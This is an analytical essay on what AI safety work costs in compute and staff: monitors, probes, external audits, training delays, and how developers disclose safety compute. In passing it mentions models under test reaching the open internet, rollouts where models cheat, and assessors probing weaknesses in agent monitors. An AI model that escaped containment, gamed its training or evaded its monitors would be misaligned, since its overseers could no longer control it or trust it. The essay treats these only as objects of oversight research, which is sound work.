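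Monitoring can also cover old records, as when Anthropic searched its logs for cases in which models under test had reached the open internet. The first review covered about 141,000 transcripts, and a later scan covered about 481 million. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* calls that scan a detailed account of "how expensive knowing is". About 9.2 million of the scanned transcripts, or 1.9%, went on to a second stage.

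The formula can be used to roughly estimate the compute involved. If the transcripts averaged 10,000 tokens, a hypothetical figure, a monitor with 10¹⁰ parameters could read all 481 million in about 68,000 GPU-hours, for $135,000. A second monitor ten times as large could read the flagged transcripts for another $26,000. Using the larger monitor for every transcript would cost about $1.35 million. None of these sums is large for a frontier developer, so the main expense may well have been staff time to design the search, check the results and investigate the incidents.

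### The fixed cost of building monitors

All the costs so far grow with the number of tokens, but a developer also has to pay to build the monitor. The developer writes instructions or collects labelled examples, trains the classifiers, connects them to the training system and tests whether they work. This setup costs about the same whether the monitor is used for one run or ten.

Labels can cost more than computation. A probe learns from examples that people have labelled as good or bad behaviour. If experts spent ten minutes on each of 5,000 transcripts at $150 an hour, the labels would cost $125,000, nearly nine times the $14,000 cost of the small monitor's chip time in the example. Another model can do some of the labelling, but people still have to check its work.

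Developers can reduce the computation needed to monitor each token by doing more preparation beforehand, or do less preparation and use more computation per token. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) compares several ways of making this trade-off. In prompted probing, the model processes the text together with a description of what to look for, and a probe then examines the resulting activations. This takes extra computation for every check, but it needs fewer labelled examples and works well on new kinds of data. The paper recommends prompted probing when a developer has enough compute for it. When compute is too limited, probes based on sparse autoencoders do better than probes on the raw activations.

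A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that breaks activations down into many features, few of which are active at once. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with ordinary probes, which look for a property named in advance. An autoencoder learns its features from unlabelled data, but researchers then have to work out what the features mean. That step is less reliable than it may appear. Shi and colleagues cite a finding that autoencoders whose features had barely moved from their random starting values scored almost as well on several common evaluations as fully trained ones. A developer that relied on those scores could pay for a tool that had learned very little.

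Training an autoencoder with a million features on a layer of width 10,000 takes about 1.2 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token, plus up to 2 × 10¹¹ to run the example model and produce the activations. With 10 billion tokens, the total is 3.2 × 10²¹ FLOP. At 40% utilisation, that is about 2,250 GPU-hours, or $4,500, the same as one run of the 10,000-task test suite. Autoencoders for 50 layers would cost about $87,000, since they can all use activations from the same pass through the model.

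Calculating all million features for one layer during monitoring would add about 10% to generation FLOP, as much as running a monitor one tenth the model's size. In the simplest designs, a monitor that uses only a hundred of the features can calculate just those, which adds almost no compute.

The fixed cost can also include delays. Anthropic paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments on unreleased models for several weeks while it built a classifier to run inside them. Most of the training has since resumed, but some environments still need manual review and others need an updated classifier. In the example, leaving a tenth of the cluster idle for three weeks would waste about 98,000 GPU-hours, 14 times what the small monitor uses in the whole stage. The loss would be smaller if other work could use the chips.

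Some of these costs recur. Training changes a model's activations, so a probe built for one model may not work on the next, or even on a later checkpoint of the same model. Monitors also need regular testing. OpenAI tests its system on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, audits current internal traffic, and has red teams look for weaknesses. This work grows with the number of models and monitors more than with the number of tokens.

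A percentage like OpenAI's 20% probably leaves most of this out, because it compares the compute used for monitoring with the compute being monitored. Suppose building and testing the monitors costs $500,000. That would add 32% to the $1.5 million cost of a single reinforcement learning stage like the one in the example, or 3.2% to each of ten such stages if the monitors were used for all of them. A small developer with one model could therefore pay a much higher overhead than a large one, even if both used the same monitors and checked every token.

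## The cost of outside audits and of waiting for results

An outside assessment uses chips for the same kinds of tests a developer runs itself. It also takes staff time at both the assessor and the developer, and the developer may have to wait for the findings before it trains or releases a model. A total in FLOP leaves out the staff time and the waiting, which can cost much more than the chips.

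### What an assessment uses and who pays

Apollo Research tests whether models deceive or work against their developers. In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), it reports that until recently, outside assessors often tested only the final checkpoint, shortly before release. An account and some free credits can be enough for such a test, but embedded assessors, who work inside the company, need much more.

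In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced work with Apollo Research, METR, the nonprofit laboratory Transluce, and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models. According to the terms quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI provides checkpoints, source code, training data, monitoring systems and conversations with its researchers, depending on the assessment. Apollo Research also gets tools and compute for its own tests.

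Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the clearest account of who pays for an outside audit. Transluce staff will spend six weeks at OpenAI from early December, and neither they nor Transluce will accept payment for the work. OpenAI will cover the compute, devices and workspace.

| Item | Who usually pays | Where it appears in a compute account |
|---|---|---|
| Use of the model | Developer, through free credits or compute | FLOP and GPU-hours, usually as inference |
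| Chips for grading and test environments | Developer if on site, otherwise the assessor | Only if they are the developer's chips |
| Developer's engineers and researchers | Developer | Nowhere |
| Secure workspace and devices | Developer if on site, otherwise the assessor | Nowhere |
| Assessor's staff | Donors, governments or clients | Nowhere |
| Waiting before the next step | Developer | GPU-hours if chips sit idle, but not FLOP |

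METR depends on donors, though a small part of its income comes from a contract with the European AI Office. It has not accepted funding from AI companies, but it uses "significant free tokens" from them for evaluations, research and engineering. Taxpayers pay the staff of the UK AI Security Institute.

The value of free tokens depends on who calculates it, because the 10,000-task suite costs about seven times as much at typical token prices as in chip time.

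Assessors also have to protect what developers give them. METR (2026) reports that attackers stole one of its access keys for public models in March and used a substantial amount of credits. In May, attackers probed its public systems and tried but failed to reach internal data. METR increased its spending on security after these incidents, which it considered near misses.

### How much staff time an assessment takes

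Published assessments range from one person working for a few weeks to a team working for several months. METR lists two exercises from 2026. In one, a METR employee spent three weeks looking for weaknesses in Anthropic's monitoring of internal agents. In the other, another employee spent three weeks doing the same at OpenAI with a colleague from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working within OpenAI for four months.

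At the $150 an hour used earlier for expert labour, assessors' time cost about $18,000 for the exercise at Anthropic and $36,000 for the one at OpenAI. If all six people in Apollo Research's team work full time, their time on the pilot will cost about $620,000. These figures exclude preparation and writing up.

The developer's staff have to keep an unreleased model running for the assessors with the right access controls while other teams change the systems around it. This gets easier once the connection works, but other demands on their time recur with every assessment. When METR reviewed Anthropic's 2025 pilot report on sabotage risks, it used internal documents, written answers to its questions, and interviews with key employees. At OpenAI, Apollo Research may publish what it learns from conversations with employees only if it can establish it independently or OpenAI formally attests to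 it, so someone at OpenAI has to check those statements.

Suppose a team of six assesses the example model for four months. It runs the short suite ten times and the 71 long hacking tasks once, which takes up to 42,500 GPU-hours. Two of the developer's engineers spend half their time helping.

| Item | Cost | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Assessor's staff | $624,000 | 77% |
| Developer's engineers | $104,000 | 13% |
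| Chip time | $85,000 | 10% |

The tests add about 1% to the GPU-hours used in training and 0.13% to the FLOP. Counting only compute would therefore capture at most a tenth of the money spent. Even if the tests were run three times, staff would still be the main expense.

METR's funding gives a rough idea of what regular assessments cost an assessor. In late 2025, METR (2025) said that each of its main areas of work, including a new programme of periodic risk assessments across the industry, could make good use of about $5 million in 2026. This figure comes from a request to donors, not a record of spending. At the rate assumed here, $5 million would pay for about eight teams like Apollo Research's. METR later raised commitments of about $71 million in six months for all its work.

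### What the EU Code of Practice requires

The Safety and Security chapter of the EU's Code of Practice requires signatories to give the teams that evaluate their models adequate compute, staff, time and engineering support. The compute must allow for long runs, parallel runs and repeats, and the teams must have enough time to design, debug, run and analyse their tests. The engineering support includes finding software bugs and refusals that would make a model look less capable than it is.

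Signatories normally also have to bring in independent outside evaluators. They are exempt if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if they searched early and found nobody qualified. After release, they have to give independent evaluators adequate access to the model free of charge, so the developer bears the cost of that access.

The chapter doesn't set a minimum number of GPU-hours or staff. If a software bug spoils a run of the long hacking tasks on the example model, repeating the run costs up to another $40,000 in chip time. A developer that budgets for only one run may therefore fall short of the requirement, even if its budget looks generous for the planned tests.

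### Anthropic's embedded evaluators

In September 2026, Anthropic promised independent evaluators from several organisations, with access comparable to that of its internal risk assessment teams. They would monitor the company's figures, check safety practices and report incidents.

In October, Anthropic said in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving the first team, from METR, "employee-like access". It was also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consulting company Accenture, and was in early discussions with others, including Hugging Face. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the METR team has six people, and Anthropic supplies their equipment and workspace.

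Six people working full time at $150 an hour would cost $36,000 a week, or $1.9 million a year. That is about 0.01% of what Anthropic would spend on compute and infrastructure in a year at its rate in the first half of 2026. Because METR doesn't take money from AI companies, donors cover this cost. Anthropic pays for the equipment, workspace and model use, and for the time its own staff spend answering questions and reviewing drafts.

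Anthropic says that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they assess or depend on it financially. A developer that covered all of an evaluator's costs could therefore undermine the evaluator's independence. Under Transluce's arrangement, the developer pays for compute and workspace but not for staff. This reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because the evaluator still needs the developer's permission to use the compute and workspace.

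The same spending on the six salaries can also produce more or less evidence. METR examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, and could freely publish its highest-level conclusions about risk. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that limits on access at OpenAI may leave Apollo Research unable to determine whether models can act against users or whether safeguards would detect this.

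Embedded assessors can avoid the large cost of holding up a finished model because they work alongside training. Assessments that follow a regular timetable don't have to hold up a model either. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assesses companies as a whole, and METR designed it to be repeated periodically, regardless of when products are released.

### Putting a price on delay

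When a developer does wait for results, the cost depends mainly on how it uses its chips in the meantime. The 1,950-chip cluster for the example training run costs $93,600 a day at $2 per GPU-hour. If the developer postpones the run by six weeks and leaves the cluster idle, it wastes 1.97 million GPU-hours, or $3.9 million, which is 47% of the cost of the run.

Most developers have other work waiting. Suppose switching the cluster to that work and back takes two days in total, and the chips run experiments for the other 40 days. The idle time falls to 94,000 GPU-hours, or $187,000. The experiments were presumably less urgent than the training run, or the developer would have done them first. If they are worth only $1.60 per GPU-hour, the developer loses another $749,000.

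Postponed revenue is a separate cost, whether or not the chips are in use. Suppose the new model would earn $150,000 a day more than the old one, after the cost of running it for customers, during the 180 days before a successor replaces it. If the new model and its successor are both six weeks late, the developer still earns the full $27 million, but later. At 10% annual interest, that delay costs about $311,000. If only the new model is late, the developer loses 42 days of extra earnings, or $6.3 million.

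| Cost of a six-week wait | Idle cluster | Redeployed cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Idle chips | $3.9 million | $187,000 |
| Lower value of replacement work | None | $749,000 |
| Later revenue, if the successor is also late | $311,000 | $311,000 |
| Total, if the successor is also late | $4.2 million | $1.2 million |
| Lost revenue, if the successor is on time | $6.3 million | $6.3 million |
| Total, if the successor is on time | $10.2 million | $7.2 million |

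A developer may also want the new model for its own research. This loss is easier to measure in days than in dollars. If research continues with the old model during the wait, the delay to research is

delay = w · (1 − 1/s)

Here w is the length of the wait and s is the speed of research with the new model, relative to its speed with the old one. If the new model makes research 10% faster, going without it for 42 days sets research back by 3.8 days. The redeployed chips can reduce this delay further, because they let researchers run some experiments earlier than planned.

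### Anthropic's decisions of November 2026

Anthropic has postponed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Its chief executive announced the delay on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). According to a passage from the essay reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Anthropic wanted time to improve the security of its model weights and the quality of its alignment, and was not responding to a safety or security incident.

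Anthropic may have lost a lot of chip time to the delay, or very little. One reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether the company had finished pretraining other models and would use the compute for their later training. The delay would then resemble the case of the redeployed cluster, or even a normal gap between runs. Another reader pointed out that Anthropic was also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety, a cost that would remain even if every chip stayed in use.

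The effect on AI progress is probably small. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) gives an estimate from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days. Lifland thinks this is slightly too low. The effect is small mainly because research and development continue during the delay. In the simple formula above, a delay of 2 to 3 days would mean that the postponed AI model made research only about 5 to 8% faster. The AI Futures Project's model is more detailed, so this calculation only illustrates how a six-week delay can have such a small effect.

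Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He is comparing the delay with Anthropic's lead over its competitors, so his view is compatible with Lifland's estimate. If a company has a three-month lead and nobody else slows down, a six-week delay uses up nearly half of that lead.

Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using the model for research aimed at making future models more capable, according to the passage quoted in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026). During the wait, Anthropic can still test the model or use it for safety research. Researchers can continue their other work with the previous model, so the wait need not leave any chips idle.

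With a model that makes research 10% faster, a 14-day wait sets research back by only 1.3 days. But the wait applies to every new frontier model, and the setback grows as models contribute more to research. If each model doubled the speed of research, each wait would set it back by 7 days. Lifland estimates that keeping the rule throughout a period of rapid AI-driven progress would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two weeks, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks.

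Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. They used the AI Futures Project's model too, so the two estimates don't independently confirm each other. They estimate that a 60-day wait, the minimum Amodei proposes for legislation, would cause a delay of about four months. Häggström considers 14 days hopelessly inadequate. He assumes that six more generations of models would follow once AI began to improve itself rapidly, an assumption he calls optimistic. Six 14-day waits would total 84 days, but the actual delay would be shorter because research would continue during each wait.

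Of Anthropic's two decisions, the one that could waste more compute is therefore the one Lifland expects to delay AI progress less. On the example cluster, postponing pretraining for six weeks could waste up to $3.9 million of chip time, while the 14-day rule could waste almost none. Lifland expects the postponement to delay dangerous capabilities by days, and the 14-day rule to delay them by weeks if Anthropic keeps it.

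## What developers disclose about safety compute

Outsiders have to estimate most of these costs because frontier developers rarely publish them. Only two companies appear to have given a percentage for safety compute. Anthropic estimated safety's share of its research compute for one week in July 2026. OpenAI promised a share of its compute to safety in 2023 and gave a figure for its monitoring overhead in 2026. Each percentage has a different denominator, so a higher number doesn't mean a company does more safety work.

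### Anthropic's estimate for one week

Anthropic estimated that safety work used about 6% of its AI R&D compute from 13 to 20 July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*. It published the figure on 17 September with the other measurements described earlier. Wheatley reports that Anthropic chose to measure compute partly because it considers compute "among the most verifiable inputs to the AI R&D process".

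Anthropic seems to have used an automated classifier to sort its computing jobs into categories. 박정환 (2026) writes in *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개*, a Korean summary of the disclosure, that an outside check of the split would require the company to publish its category definitions with the figures and a checker to rerun the classifier on a random sample of the jobs.

According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic's 6% estimate excludes compute for work that improves both capability and safety, which isn't counted as safety research, and a separate pool of compute for safety classifiers. Anthropic therefore calls the estimate conservative.

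The first exclusion could matter a lot. Suppose another 10% of R&D compute went to work with both purposes, such as training a model to follow instructions more reliably. Counting all of that work would raise safety's share from 6% to 16%, and counting half would raise it to 11%, so two companies doing identical work could publish different numbers.

A classifier that checks customers' conversations uses inference compute, which isn't part of R&D. Anyone who includes that compute in the safety total also has to include it in the total for all work, so that the first is still a share of the second.

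Sorting errors could push the estimate the other way. Suppose the classifier correctly labels 90% of safety compute but also labels 3% of all other compute as safety. The estimate would then be 6% when the true share was about 3.4%. Mislabelling other compute has a large effect because there is so much more of it. A check on a random sample would therefore be useful even if the definitions were clear.

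It also matters whether the 6% is a share of GPU-hours or of FLOP, which IT之家 doesn't specify. If safety work ran at 5% utilisation and everything else at 40%, 6% of the GPU-hours would be only 0.8% of the FLOP, while 6% of the FLOP would be 34% of the GPU-hours. The real gap between the two measures is probably much smaller, because ordinary research also includes a lot of slow text generation. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes a public account in GPU-hours, which would remove this ambiguity.

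A single week is also a small sample of a developer's work. Suppose a company uses 50,000 GPU-hours a week for safety research and 450,000 for other research, so safety's share is 10%. When the company starts the example training run on 1,950 chips, the run adds about 328,000 GPU-hours a week, and safety's share falls to 6% even though the company hasn't cut any safety work. If the run lasts 90 days, the share over the whole year is 8.6%.

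The week in July may not have been typical. A large training run would have lowered the share, and a round of safety tests before a release would have raised it. Anthropic has since moved researchers from capabilities to safety and postponed its next pretraining run, so its current share could be higher. Weekly figures would show how much the share normally varies.

Even an accurate figure for safety's annual share of compute would be a poor measure of effort. According to IT之家, Anthropic says that safety research usually needs less compute than frontier training. A team that spends a month reading transcripts may use almost no chip time. Staff accounted for about 90% of the cost of the hypothetical outside assessment discussed earlier. Anthropic also describes its measurements as prototypes and says that comparing companies would require common methods and independent verification.

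### The 12% figure

Anthropic's other compute percentage, about 12%, concerns AI-led research and isn't safety's share of all R&D compute. Sources disagree about what it measures. EconoTimes reports that AI-driven research used about 12% of the company's R&D compute, while IT之家 and 박정환 report that safety took about 12% of the compute within AI-led research.

Both are compatible with the other published numbers. Using about 15,000 tasks drawn from internal records, Anthropic estimated that Claude led about 26% of its AI R&D work in August, up from less than 1% in February. Tasks differ enormously in the compute they need, so AI-led research could make up 26% of the work but only 12% of the compute.

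The reading in IT之家 and 박정환 would mean that safety takes a larger share of compute in AI-led research than elsewhere. If AI-led research used 26% of R&D compute and 12% of that went to safety, safety would take only about 4% of the remaining compute, for an overall share of 6%. Adding the 12% to the 6% to get an 18% share for safety would be wrong on either reading.

Anthropic's figures on agent oversight don't show how much compute monitoring uses. The company reported that monitors covered all agent actions in August. One system checks actions before they run, and it blocked about 0.002% of more than a billion decisions, or roughly 20,000. A second system reviews records afterwards and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, of which about 50 reach human reviewers. To estimate the compute, outsiders would also need to know how large the monitors are and how much text they process.

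### OpenAI's promise of 20%

In July 2023, OpenAI set up a Superalignment team to find ways of controlling AI systems much smarter than people. Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, led the team. OpenAI promised to dedicate "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to the problem.

The words "secured to date" limit OpenAI's promise to a share of the compute it already had, or had arranged to get, in July 2023, so later purchases don't count. The promise could still mean either a single allotment spread over four years or a fifth of that capacity each year.

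The difference is large when a company grows quickly. Josh You estimates in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that OpenAI's compute spending roughly triples each year. Suppose OpenAI had secured 100 units of compute by July 2023, used 100 units in the following year, and then tripled its use each year. It would use 4,000 units over four years.

| Reading of the promise | Units for safety over four years | Share of all compute used |
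|---|---|---|
| 20% of the secured compute, once | 20 | 0.5% |
| 20% of the secured compute, every year | 80 | 2% |
| 20% of all compute used | 800 | 20% |

Headlines about "20% of OpenAI's compute" suggest the last row, but the original wording fits the first row best.

Leike resigned in May 2024, less than a year after the promise, and wrote that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI disbanded the team the same month. *Fortune* then reported, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the team, that OpenAI had never provided the promised compute and had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for GPUs. One of them said that OpenAI had never made clear how to calculate the 20%.

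These accounts came from unnamed sources, and OpenAI hasn't published usage records that would confirm or refute them. The accounts are consistent with Leike's public statement that compute was short. A shortage alone wouldn't prove that OpenAI broke the promise, because the company could have planned to provide most of the compute in later years.

In August 2024, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, restated the commitment as at least 20% of computing resources for safety efforts across the entire company. He presented this as what OpenAI had said in July 2023, but the new version counted the work of every safety team, which made the target easier to reach. It also no longer limited the total to compute secured by then, which could make the target much harder to reach.

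OpenAI doesn't appear to have published an account of its progress under either version. The original four years end in July 2027. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) describes the AI Futures Project's proposed minimum share for safety research. Any such proposal would need a definition precise enough to prevent the same dispute.

In August 2026, OpenAI gave an overhead of about 20% for its new monitoring system, but that figure is unrelated to this promise. Constantin reports that the percentage applies to the compute cost of the work the system covers. It includes only monitoring, not alignment research. OpenAI could therefore spend that much on monitoring and still fall far short of 20% of its computing resources.

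### Anthropic's figures for investors

Companies must file a registration statement with the US Securities and Exchange Commission before selling shares to the American public. Anthropic filed a preliminary version, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), on 26 October and can still change it. It describes Anthropic as a public benefit corporation, which must balance its shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose, in this case the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. This legal duty doesn't set a minimum amount of spending on safety.

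Anthropic's compute spending is growing so fast that a percentage from July is a poor guide to dollar amounts a year earlier or later. Josh You puts the company's spending on compute and infrastructure at almost $10 billion for July to September 2026, more than in the first half of the year. That is an annual rate of almost $40 billion, compared with $433 million in 2023.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts Anthropic's compute commitments at roughly $800 billion, or about 20 years of spending at the third-quarter rate. The commitments make sense only if Anthropic expects its spending to keep growing. Because they are for future computing, they don't belong in the denominator of a percentage for 2026.

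These totals combine safety spending with all other spending. The filing doesn't appear to give a separate figure for safety. American accounting rules don't require one, and a company can report its research and computing costs without saying what each project was for.

The 6% allows a rough guess at the dollar cost of safety work. If half of Anthropic's compute and infrastructure spending in the third quarter went to R&D, safety work at 6% of that half cost about $300 million in the quarter, or $23 million a week. The quarterly figure would be $180 million if R&D took 30% of the spending and $420 million if it took 70%. The 50% share is an assumption borrowed from Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI in 2025. The guess also assumes that one week represents the quarter and that each unit of compute costs the same whatever its use.

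Mowshowitz thinks the filing plays down both the danger of AI and Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. As Mowshowitz reads it, the filing told investors that Anthropic would slow development only as part of an industry-wide effort. Five weeks later, Anthropic announced that it had unilaterally postponed pretraining. A company has reason to make its safety costs look modest when preparing to sell shares and large when defending its safety record, so a number with a fixed definition would be more useful than either description.

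### OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

As far as is known, OpenAI has not published an equivalent of Anthropic's 6%. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI do not appear to have published any percentage for safety compute, whether as a share of a training run, of R&D or of the whole company.

The system cards and model cards that developers release with new models mainly report what the developers tested and what they found. The cards may give the number of tasks and attempts, but frontier developers usually keep the number of active parameters secret, so outsiders can't work out how much compute the tests took.

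Meta has at times published more about training. Its model card for Llama 3.1, its 2024 model family, reports a training total of 39.3 million H100-hours. That total is a good denominator for calculating safety's share of compute, but Meta didn't publish a matching figure for safety tests.

Financial accounts are even less helpful for companies with many other businesses. Meta and Alphabet, Google's parent company, report R&D spending that covers much more than AI models. Meta's past figures for "safety and security" spending are easy to misread because they include policing its social networks.

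If a company doesn't publish a figure, outsiders can't check its claim to spend more on safety than a competitor, though the lack of a figure doesn't show that it spends little. Some developers may not have a figure to publish, since they would first need to label their computing jobs by purpose. Labeling would take some effort, but Anthropic's estimate suggests that it is feasible at the scale of a frontier company.

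### What regulators can see

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation for the authorities. The documentation must state the training compute (for example, in FLOP), the training time, and the known or estimated energy consumption. If a model poses systemic risk, the developer must also describe its evaluation methods and results, and any internal or external adversarial testing.

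The AI Office and national authorities can request this documentation, but the developer doesn't have to publish it. The authorities must protect trade secrets and other confidential information. Companies that build products on the model receive a shorter set of documents, which doesn't have to include training compute. The public receives a summary of the training data.

Developers have commercial and security reasons not to publish detailed compute figures. A competitor that knew a model's training compute and training time could estimate the size of the cluster, and could learn from detailed figures by stage how the developer achieved an improvement. Safety's share of R&D compute reveals less, because it shows neither the total nor the methods. A developer could publish that share and give the more sensitive numbers only to regulators.

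The documentation won't necessarily show regulators what share of compute went to safety evaluations. The European Commission's guidelines exempt evaluations from the training total, so a developer can comply without calculating how much compute they used. The documentation would then include the test results but not the compute used to produce them. The AI Office can ask for further information, and would have reason to if it doubted that a company's evaluators had adequate resources.

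Erben and colleagues propose that developers notify the authorities when they commit resources to pretraining, before the run has used the compute. A regulator could then also receive some figures earlier than anyone else outside the developer. Of the developers of reasoning models they discuss, only DeepSeek had shared detailed information about its training methods or compute allocation, so they had to base much of their guidance on limited data and informal conversations with employees of AI companies.

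Developers of open models below the systemic-risk threshold are largely exempt from the documentation duty, but some publish more than the act requires larger companies to tell the authorities.

### Stage-by-stage accounts

DeepSeek's 2024 report on its V3 model gives the GPU-hours for each stage of the final training. Pretraining took 2.664 million, extending the length of text the model could handle took 119,000, and post-training took 5,000, for a total of 2.788 million. The total excludes earlier research and experiments.

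DeepSeek's breakdown of GPU-hours by training stage makes it much easier to judge whether a test uses a lot of compute. A round of tests that took 18,000 GPU-hours would use 0.6% of the total but 3.6 times as many GPU-hours as post-training. Readers couldn't make the second comparison if DeepSeek had published only the total.

The Olmo 3 account goes further because it includes development, and Moshi's logs also separate evaluation from training. Neither isolates safety work. Anthropic does, but it publishes only a percentage. A disclosure combining both approaches would list GPU-hours by stage and by purpose, with a separate category for work that serves both safety and capability.

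The table lists the published percentages for safety, evaluation and monitoring. It also includes Anthropic's figure for AI-led research, because readers can mistake it for a safety share. "Compute" means the developer didn't give a clear unit. The Olmo 3 figure is a share of elapsed time, calculated from the hours its developers reported.

| Figure | Numerator | Denominator | Period | Unit | Status |
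|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, about 6% | Safety work, without dual-purpose work or safety classifiers | AI R&D compute | 13–20 July 2026 | Compute | Estimated |
| Anthropic, about 12% | AI-led research, or safety within it (accounts differ) | AI R&D compute, or its AI-led part | 13–20 July 2026 | Compute | Estimated |
| OpenAI, 20% | Work on aligning superintelligence | Compute secured by July 2023 | Four years from July 2023 | Compute | Promised |
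| OpenAI, at least 20% | Safety efforts across the company | Computing resources | Restated August 2024, no clear end date | Compute | Promised |
| OpenAI, about 20% | New monitoring system | Inference compute being monitored | August 2026 | Compute | Estimated |
| Moshi, 7.2% | Evaluation of all kinds | All compute for developing the model | Nine months | GPU-hours | Measured |
| Moshi, 2.8% | Validation during training | All compute for developing the model | Nine months | GPU-hours | Measured |
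| Moshi, 11% | Ablations and safety analyses, which overlap with the two rows above | All compute for developing the model | Nine months | GPU-hours | Measured |
| Olmo 3, about 25% | Evaluation, merging and checkpoint confirmation | One round of fine-tuning and checking | About two days | Calendar time | Measured, approximate |

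## Where the same spending is counted twice

Published percentages for safety compute can overlap, so adding them or presenting them as separate can count the same spending twice. For example, adding Moshi's 11% for ablations and safety analyses to its 7.2% for evaluation would be double counting.

Two other problems look similar to double counting. First, one activity may serve two purposes. For example, a developer may run a hacking test both to judge danger and to measure programming skill. The test has a single cost, but no measurement can show which purpose it belongs to, so people have to agree on a rule. Second, several parties may each pay for the same test. The spending is then duplicated, so a total that includes every payment is correct even if some of the money was wasted.

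Agent benchmarks are one example of duplicated spending. HAL cost about $40,000, and Ndzomga spent another $46,000 on what Hugging Face describes as an independent reproduction. Together the two projects cost about $86,000, so subtracting either sum would understate what the field pays. A developer, an academic group, an auditor and a journalist may each run the same benchmark on the same models, because most evaluators publish a single score instead of detailed results that others could reuse.

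Hugging Face argues that using each result from the most expensive benchmarks twice would save more than all the methods of shortening tests combined. That seems optimistic, since using a result twice halves the cost per use, and the task filter described earlier saves about as much or more on agent tests. Some repetition is also worth paying for, because an auditor can't check a developer's results by reusing them.

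### A ledger of 100 units

Suppose we divide a developer's R&D GPU-hours for one year into 100 equal units. Training takes 30 units, including 2 for tests and 3 for monitoring. The safety team reports 8 units, which include those same 5 plus 3 for its own research.

| Work | Units | In the training report | In the safety report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training itself | 25 | 25 | 0 |
| Tests during training | 2 | 2 | 2 |
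| Monitoring of training | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Safety team's own research | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Other R&D | 67 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 30 | 8 |

Adding the two reports gives 38 units, but the chips did only 33 units of work. The correct sum subtracts the overlap once:

training + safety − overlap = 30 + 8 − 5 = 33

Both reports are accurate on their own. The training manager needs to know what the runs cost altogether, and the safety team needs to know how much compute its work used. The double counting happens when someone adds the two totals, and the error can carry over into other figures. An analyst who subtracts 38 from 100 would conclude that other R&D took 62 units, when it took 67.

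The overlap can also distort overheads. Tests and monitoring used 5 units and training itself used 25, an overhead of 20%. Dividing the safety team's 8 units by the same 25 gives 32%, but that figure includes research separate from the training runs. The safety team's share of all R&D compute is 8%. A developer could prevent most of these errors by publishing the table's five rows, which don't overlap, instead of the two totals.

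### Tests and graders with two uses

Subtraction doesn't determine how to label work that serves two purposes. Suppose 1 of the 2 units of testing measures programming and hacking skill, and the product team would have run those tests anyway to choose between checkpoints. Removing that unit from the safety total lowers safety's share from 8% to 7%.

Graders can instead raise the share. Suppose 4 of the 25 units of training went to models that score rollouts and also flag signs of cheating. Reclassifying these graders as safety work raises the share from 8% to 12%. The two reports would then add up to 42 units, although the chips still did only 33 units of computation.

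The chips do the same work in all three versions. The developer would have to more than double the safety team's research to raise its safety share by 4 points through new work. Reward models can use significant compute, as Epoch AI notes, so relabelling them as safety spending can be an easy way to report a higher share.

If nobody acts on the graders' flags, the graders only help to train the model. If flagged rollouts earn a lower reward, running the graders can count as safety work and probably also as training compute under the EU rule, as with the monitors discussed earlier. The safety and training-compute totals measure different things, so the same GPU-hours can appear in both as long as nobody adds the totals together.

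Anthropic left dual-purpose work out of its 6% estimate, so that figure is comparable to the ledger's 7%. Readers can't calculate the equivalent of the 12% without knowing how much dual-purpose work Anthropic left out.

### Safetywashing

Even a benchmark with "safety" in its name may mostly measure general ability. In *Safetywashing*, named after the practice of presenting capability gains as safety progress, Ren and colleagues (2024) combined each model's results on standard capability benchmarks into one score, then checked how closely its results on safety benchmarks followed that score. Results on many safety benchmarks followed it closely, so a developer could improve them simply by training a larger model. They recommended that safety research pursue goals that are empirically separable from general capability.

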